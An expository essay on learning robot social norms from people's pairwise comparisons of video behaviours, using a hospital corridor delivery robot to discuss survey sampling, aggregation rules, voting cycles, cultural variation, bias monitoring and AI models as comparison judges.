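If people held robots and humans to the same norms, a designer could get much of what a robot needs to know from staff manuals or videos of considerate nurses. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and most of it comes from dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several.

In 2015, Malle and colleagues gave Americans a version of the mine story in which the agent could divert the train onto a side track, where it would kill one miner instead of four. Participants expected this sacrifice more of robots than of humans. Komatsu and colleagues later reanalysed data from this research and ran two new experiments. The table shows how many participants thought the sacrifice permissible.

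| Participants and dilemma | For a robot | For a human |
|---|---|---|
| United States, side track (2015 data) | 73.5% | 65.4% |
| Japan, side track | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| United States, chute | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Japan, chute | 50.6% | 39.7% |

The gap in the 2015 data is small enough to be due to chance, and the American participants in the chute study made no real distinction between robots and humans. Komatsu and colleagues also mention later American replications, unpublished at the time, that found indistinguishable norms for the two. Only the Japanese participants clearly gave robots more licence to intervene.

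Other studies suggest that the answer depends on the dilemma. In *AI in the Sky*, participants applied the same norms to a human drone pilot and two artificial agents, and more than 80% said that the agent should launch a missile strike. *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2023) found similar norms for humans and robots in the trolley problem, which resembles the side-track story. In the footbridge dilemma, where the sacrifice is more personal, participants were more likely to think that a robot should act than that a human should.

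Differences in blame have been more consistent. In the chute experiment, participants blamed humans and robots about equally for intervening (41.2 and 42.4), but they blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing (23.7 against 14.3). This difference was not significant among the Americans alone, although their sample was much smaller than the Japanese one. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports three earlier studies by Malle and Scheutz in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and humans more for action than for inaction.

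Some people do not think a robot can deserve blame. In the chute experiment, 18.2% of participants who judged a robot raised this kind of objection when explaining their blame ratings, for example that it was only a machine or that its designers were responsible. Only 4.6% did so when explaining what was permissible. People are therefore more willing to apply norms to a robot than to blame it, which is another reason to ask respondents about norms.

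People may also apply different standards of evidence to robots and humans. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports more than 80 randomised experiments and concludes that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, respondents may be too lenient towards a lucky robot. They might criticise a porter for going ahead without knowing whether there was room, but see nothing wrong when the robot does so in h3.

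These experiments give good reason to show respondents a robot rather than a human actor. They also suggest including executions in which the robot does nothing, such as one where it drives past a patient who has dropped a walking stick. A study limited to how the robot should move around people would miss any duty to stop and help. None of the experiments was about corridor etiquette, so they don't show whether a robot should give way more often than a nurse.

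## Whose norms the comparisons capture

Even a carefully worded question reveals only the norms of the people who answer it. The first corridor survey treated its 100 respondents as one group, but in a hospital, nurses who wait for a robot's deliveries have different stakes in how it behaves than patients who share the corridor with it.

Suppose a designer surveys 60 staff and 40 patients. In both groups, 73% prefer h1 to h3 and 88% prefer h3 to h4, as before. The groups disagree about how h2, in which the robot gives way and the delivery is late, compares with h3, in which the robot goes ahead and there is room for both. When the value of h3 is set to 0 and the patient's conduct is left to chance, the robot ought to give way only if h2 has a positive value.

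| Respondents | Prefer h2 to h3 | Value of h2 | 95% confidence interval | Ought the robot to give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 staff | 24 (40%) | −0.41 | −0.93 to 0.12 | No such obligation |
| 40 patients | 29 (72.5%) | 0.97 | 0.26 to 1.68 | Yes |
| All 100 | 53 (53%) | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.52 | Yes |

The pooled interval includes 0, so the obligation could easily be an accident of sampling. The gap between the two groups is 1.37, with an interval from about 0.5 to 2.3. The survey is therefore much better evidence that staff and patients disagree than that people at the hospital overall want the robot to give way. A designer who published only the pooled result would leave out the better-supported finding. The intervals that Sarathy and colleagues use to separate ignorance from disagreement would show an even split, but not that the split is between people who wait for deliveries and people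 who may have to step aside.

### Who is asked and who is affected

The mix of respondents can decide the result. If patients make up a share s of the sample, a majority prefers h2 when

0.40(1 − s) + 0.725s > 0.5,

which requires s to be more than about 31%. With 75 staff and 25 patients, only 48% would prefer h2 and the obligation would disappear, although nobody had changed their mind. This could easily happen in practice, because staff stay for years and have work email addresses, whereas patients go home after a few days. The patients who walk most slowly may also be too ill to watch videos.

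A designer can correct for this by giving some answers more weight, but must first decide which population the sample should represent, and that is not a statistical question. It could be everyone in the building, where staff may outnumber patients, or only the people the robot meets in the corridor. If 80% of the people it meets there are patients, weighting the answers to match raises the share preferring h2 to 66%.

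Some of the people a robot affects will not be in any sample. According to *To Smile or Not to Smile*, a study of delivery robots on pavements, most people who come across these robots have not explicitly chosen to interact with them. Robohub's list of the groups that the Open Roboethics initiative consulted includes passers-by only if they count as users. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about two situations, one in which an older adult sorts pills and one in which a child plays a game. Because the survey was of adults, it leaves out the child. The ordinary adults made their own ethical choices, while the experts applied formal ethical frameworks, so a difference between their answers would not show that experts have different norms.

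Relatives or carers can answer for people who cannot take part, but they have interests of their own. For example, a nurse who answers for a confused patient is also waiting for the robot's delivery.

### Pooling, separating and protecting

Pooling the answers gives every respondent one vote per pair. A designer could instead fit separate values for each group, or even each person, and average them. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues did this in 2018 with data from 1.3 million people who had judged dilemmas about self-driving cars. The two procedures can give different results. Suppose 12 of the 60 staff and 37 of the 40 patients prefer h2. Pooling puts support for h2 at 49%, which gives no obligation. The separate values are −1.39 for staff and 2.51 for patients, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.17, which gives the obligation. Averaging favours groups that are nearly unanimous,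 even if they have little at stake, as with the squeaky wheels.

Separate norms avoid this problem when groups use different places. A robot could follow one set of norms in a ward corridor and another in a service corridor that only staff use. But the designer would need new comparisons for the service corridor, because the staff in the survey were judging how a robot should treat patients. Estimates from smaller samples are also less precise. The interval for the 40 patients is almost twice as wide as the interval for all 100 respondents. Separate norms also do not help in the ward corridor itself, where one encounter affects both the walking patient and the waiting nurse.

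Engineers can at least postpone the choice. Oliehoek and Siebert, with colleagues at Delft University of Technology, propose a method called MORAL, which combines several people's demonstrations of social norms without fixing in advance how much each should count. It then tunes the robot interactively towards a particular balance. This approach keeps the disagreement between people visible for longer, though someone still has to choose the balance.

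Another approach protects the people who would bear the harm. If patients are the ones who have to step aside, the robot has a duty to give way whenever their own comparisons imply that duty, however many staff take part. This doesn't make the robot breach any of the staff's norms. Under the staff's values, giving way is worth 1.0 or −0.41 and going ahead is worth 0 or −2.0, so neither action dominates and the staff's norms permit both. Giving way is the only action that both groups' norms permit.

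The table shows how the result depends on the rule and the sample, if the proportions within each group stay the same.

| Rule | 60 staff, 40 patients | 75 staff, 25 patients |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per respondent | Must give way | May go ahead |
| Equal weight for each group | Must give way | Must give way |
| Protect those who must step aside | Must give way | Must give way |

However, the protective rule does not cover the harm to another patient whom a late delivery may leave in bed without painkillers. Under DAU, the robot could be obliged to deliver on time only if going ahead dominated giving way. That cannot happen while people prefer h1, where everything goes well, to h4, where the patient must step aside. The model therefore gives the patient in bed no protection, however painful the wait. To protect both patients, a designer must consider how likely and how serious each harm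 is, which DAU does not do.

It makes sense to derive the obligations under several of these rules for combining respondents' comparisons before choosing one. Similarly, Abbas says in Oregon State University's *A world of ethical autonomous systems* (2022) that his tools should let philosophers and policymakers "experiment with the consequences of different ethics rule sets".

### Why majorities can go round in a circle

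Pooling can also produce cycles, as it did with the three videos of a robot passing a patient. Suppose the robot comes up behind a slow patient and can overtake, follow, or take a detour through the service corridor. Three groups of equal size rank these options:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, who want speed | Overtake | Detour | Follow |
| Patients, who want the robot out of the way | Detour | Follow | Overtake |
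| Porters, who want the service corridor clear | Follow | Overtake | Detour |

Majorities prefer overtaking to a detour, a detour to following, and following to overtaking. A different pair of groups forms each majority, so no single majority holds all three preferences.

If the hospital votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option it leaves until last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the norm. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by giving all three options the same value, but DAU then permits all of them, so the robot may overtake even though two thirds of respondents would rather it followed. A robot could instead pick one of the three at random with equal probability, since no option beats that lottery on average. But people would find the robot hard to predict, and predictability is one of the main reasons to have norms.

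The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting produces no cycle if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal. The middle voter's ideal then wins. If five people think a robot should pass at 40, 60, 70, 90 and 120 centimetres, 70 beats every other distance. A designer who asks only about distance, and keeps the speed constant, is therefore fairly safe from cycles. They can still occur with overtaking, following and taking a detour, because these options do not lie on any line that all three groups share.

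### Who designs the behaviours

Respondents choose between behaviours that someone else has designed, and that person can change the outcome without influencing a single answer. Suppose the designer of the second survey adds h5, in which the robot goes ahead, there is room for both, and it sounds a chime as it passes. One hundred respondents compare each pair:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
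|---|---|---|
| h2 and h3 | 53 | 47 |
| h3 and h5 | 70 | 30 |
| h2 and h5 | 55 | 45 |

When every pair has the same number of answers, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by total wins. Here h2 has 108, h3 has 117 and h5 has 75, so the model puts h2 about 0.12 below h3. The obligation to give way disappears, even though a majority prefers h2 to h3. This happens because many people dislike the chime, and h3 gains more from comparison with it than h2 does.

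Checking the model's predictions would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts that 47% prefer h2 to h3, and the actual figure of 53% is close enough that the difference could be due to chance. A designer should instead derive the obligations with and without each optional behaviour, and collect extra answers about any pair that decides an obligation.

The choice of behaviours in the survey also limits which preferences respondents can express. If every video of the robot giving way to a resting patient ends in a late delivery, respondents cannot show that they would like the robot to set out five minutes earlier.

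### How much people's norms vary

The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, is the best-known attempt to compare moral preferences across countries. Visitors to a website decided which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. They made 39.6 million decisions in 233 countries and territories. Averaged over the dilemmas' other features, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones. This preference was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. A single worldwide sample would therefore have produced a norm about age that many countries support only weakly.

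The standard error of the 49-point figure is less than 0.1 points, but a large sample can still be biased. The participants were volunteers with internet access, and young, educated men were overrepresented. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also objected that participants had to pick one side and could not say that the car should treat people equally. When Bigman and Gray offered that option, most of their participants chose it. The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argued that a choice in a single emergency is a poor guide to the rule that every car should follow. Her point also applies to the corridor. A patient loses very little by stepping aside once, but if every robot in the hospital relies on patients stepping aside, the robots effectively have the right of way.

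Studies suggest that cultural differences in how people judge humans do not extend straightforwardly to how they judge robots. In the mine experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, American and Japanese participants were 17 percentage points apart on whether a human could open the chute, but only about 4 points apart on whether a robot could.

Michiel Joosse and colleagues found something similar with personal space when they surveyed 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina in 2014 about how a robot should approach a small group. Respondents generally wanted the robot to stay out of people's intimate space, but Chinese respondents accepted closer approaches than Americans did. Argentinians answered much like Americans. Yet when Agnieszka Sorokowska and colleagues asked 8,943 people in 42 countries how close a stranger should stand, Argentinians chose the shortest distance, under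 80 centimetres, compared with about 1.4 metres in Romania. A designer who used data on distances between people to program a robot for Buenos Aires might bring it too close. However, the robot survey was small, and the two studies used different methods.

People in the same place also differ. Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera, of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, studied how people want a robot arm to move in household tasks such as loading a dishwasher. They tested their method with 10 people, then had 20 others explore different ways of performing several tasks. Preferences varied between users and between tasks, especially over how smooth the movement should be. Participants also wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations, which supports asking people what they prefer instead of copying what they do.

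The study is weaker evidence that norms vary from person to person. According to *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a news release from the journal's publisher, ELSP, Hertel compared the differences to driving on the right in the United States and on the left in Britain. But a whole country shares that rule, whereas the study measured individual tastes in short tasks. The researchers also found some common trends, including a desire for smooth movement.

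When people differ only in taste, the robot can often adapt to each person. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations*, de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues (2022) trained a robot to move around people the way each user had demonstrated. Users found this more comfortable than conventional navigation. A hospital robot could keep a patient's preferred distance in that patient's room, but in a crowded corridor it needs a rule that everyone can anticipate.

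### Seven troubles with norm-following robots

Even a perfectly representative survey could leave a robot with bad norms. Two philosophers have listed seven problems with robots that follow social norms, and each problem affects comparisons differently.

Norm bias arises when the people who choose the norms overlook other groups. In the philosophers' example, a receptionist robot politely asks visitors to uncover their faces. This is a common expectation in western European workplaces, but the request may insult a Muslim woman who wears a veil. A broader sample of respondents helps only if the videos include such a visitor. Otherwise, veiled respondents will only judge how the robot treats people with bare faces, and their comparisons will miss the problem.

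Paternalism is a danger when experts decide what is good for everyone else. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) describes a procedure in which philosophers, lawyers and other professionals start from general principles, draft rules to fit the robot's capabilities, and revise them until they no longer conflict. The philosophers worry that such a robot might, for example, ignore any command that contains a swear word. Comparisons give users more say. The charge of paternalism is also weaker against rules that restrict only the robot, since a robot that gives way does not stop a patient from doing anything.

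Letting users decide leads to the tyranny of the majority, in which 51% can impose a norm on the other 49%. Requiring a larger majority does not solve this, because it protects norms that are already popular, and racial segregation once had wide support among white Americans. The protective rule in the corridor partly addresses the problem, but it works only if the survey identifies the minority and the designer recognises the harm. Some limits, such as a ban on discrimination, should not depend on a survey.

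Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately dislike a norm but follow it because they think everyone else supports it. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found this among students who felt uneasy about heavy drinking and thought their fellow students did not. If a robot followed such a norm, people would see its behaviour as further evidence that the norm was popular. Confidential comparisons are a good remedy because respondents give their own view. Paying respondents to guess the most common answer is useful for measuring shared expectations, but here it would reproduce the mistake. A designer should ask respondents both what they prefer and what they expect others to prefer. If 70 of 100 respondents are happy for the robot to go ahead but most of them expect the others to object, the norm may have little real support.

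People can also keep following a norm out of habit after openly rejecting it. Staff at a company that supports equality might still recommend a male voice for a robot that gives orders. Comparisons are particularly vulnerable to this because quick judgements of short videos invite habitual reactions. One test is to show half the respondents the same behaviour with a different voice, or with a patient of a different sex. If the answers change and respondents cannot defend the difference, the designer has found a habit that the robot should not learn as an obligation.

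Norms also become outdated, sometimes within weeks, as handshakes did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The first people to abandon a norm look like people who are breaking it, so a robot that learns by observation may change too late or too soon. Malle and colleagues propose repeated evaluation with feedback from the community. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) presents a robot whose behaviour users can adjust after training, so new answers need not require retraining. But small changes are hard to detect. The pooled obligation in the corridor reflects the answers of 53% of respondents and would disappear after a shift of 4 percentage points, while two surveys of 100 people cannot reliably detect a shift of less than about 14 points.

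Finally, robots themselves change norms. Patients would have to learn what a nurse-like robot cannot do, and might come to accept machine care as normal. In the corridor, patients who have lived for a year with a robot that never gives way may stop expecting it to. Few of them would then say in a new survey that it should give way, and the robot's behaviour would appear justified. The hospital could guard against this by surveying people before the robot arrives and keeping a ward without robots for comparison.

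The list rests mostly on hypothetical robots and research about people, so it does not show how often these problems occur. The philosophers recommend group discussions about which norms people really endorse, and design work that includes marginalised groups, rather than giving up on norm-following robots.

### Bias in learned navigation

In *From Learning to Relearning*, Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) look at bias in robots that learn to move among people by imitating them. Brandão, Magnusson and Mansouri (2022) summarise the paper's examples in *Responsible Robotics*: such a robot may come closer to members of some groups or make them wait longer. Unequal treatment can also arise without prejudice, because a robot may recognise some people less reliably, and Brandão and colleagues warn that it is then more likely to collide with them.

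Hurtado and colleagues propose that a robot learn in two stages. It first learns from demonstrations, with social norms as constraints. In the second stage, "relearning", the system analyses the robot's output as it operates and updates the model to reduce bias.

Learned obligations need similar monitoring, because an overall rate can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a robot ought to give way with a probability of at least 0.9. It gives way in 792 of 800 encounters with people on foot, but in only 158 of 200 (79%) with wheelchair users. Its overall rate is 95%, so it still meets the obligation. A model checker cannot detect the disparity if the model does not record who uses a wheelchair.

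A designer who records it then has to decide which differences are unfair. Unequal treatment is sometimes right, since a patient with a walking frame should probably get more room than a porter. Respondents can help by comparing behaviours that differ only in whom the robot meets. But if they consistently favour doctors over cleaners, the designer needs a principle rather than more comparisons to decide whether the robot should do the same.

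### When AI models do the comparing

Engineers already train robots on comparisons made by AI models, which avoids the problem of human fatigue. In *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model, GPT-5-mini, compares the movements of a simulated four-legged robot by answering separate questions about whether the robot kept to the commanded speed, stayed stable and moved smoothly. The answers are used to train a scoring model, and the robot learns to earn high scores. On flat ground, slopes, stairs and obstacles, the resulting robots performed about as well as, or better than, robots trained with an expert's reward function.

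Chen, Lin and colleagues checked the language model's judgements on 100 pairs:

| Question | Agreement with the expert's reward function |
|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 63% |
| Which keeps closer to the commanded speed? | 88% |
| Which is more stable? | 76% |
| Which is smoother? | 98% |

Specific questions helped, and they might help human respondents too. But the standard of correctness was a formula written by an engineer. The researchers also wrote the three criteria and chose how much each should count, with smoothness mattering more on stairs than on flat ground. The robot therefore learned the engineers' view of good walking. This is reasonable for walking, where most people agree on what counts as a stumble, but nobody has a correct formula for corridor etiquette.

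In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on 181,692 examples from an AI model, including scores and comparisons of how well robots had performed manipulation tasks. They then checked the smaller model against human judgements on a sample of 1,000 cases. Its comparisons had a correlation of 0.55 with people's judgements, while its scores had a correlation of 0.42. This is further evidence for preferring comparisons to ratings.

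The scores and comparisons in the training data contradicted each other in about 20% of cases. Wang and colleagues resolved the contradictions by changing the scores to fit the comparisons. For example, if the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best but their scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the algorithm replaces the 3 and the 2 with their average, 2.5, which it rounds up to 3. The comparisons themselves formed cycles in fewer than 1% of groups, and experts corrected these by hand. This low rate is not very reassuring for social norms, because no group had more than three items and the comparisons came from one AI model. When a cycle comes from a real conflict between nurses, patients and porters, an expert who corrects it has to choose whose wishes to ignore.

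An AI model's answers also tend to hide how divided people are. If the model picks h2 over h3 every time the designer asks, 100 repetitions look like a unanimous vote. Adding half an answer to each side would give h2 a value of 5.3, compared with 0.12 from the survey of staff and patients. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers, as *MAPL* does, removes some random errors, but the answers still come from a single model. The designer could tell the model to answer as a nurse or as a patient, but would need real nurses and patients to check whether its answers were accurate. Local rules are likely to be especially difficult, because AI models often failed to work out unfamiliar norms in the NormGym tests.

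A model's overall agreement with people does not show whose norm it has learned. In the second survey, a model that always ranks h2 higher agrees with 53% of respondents, and one that always ranks h3 higher agrees with 47%. These scores are close, even though the first model has learned the patients' norm and the second has learned the staff's.
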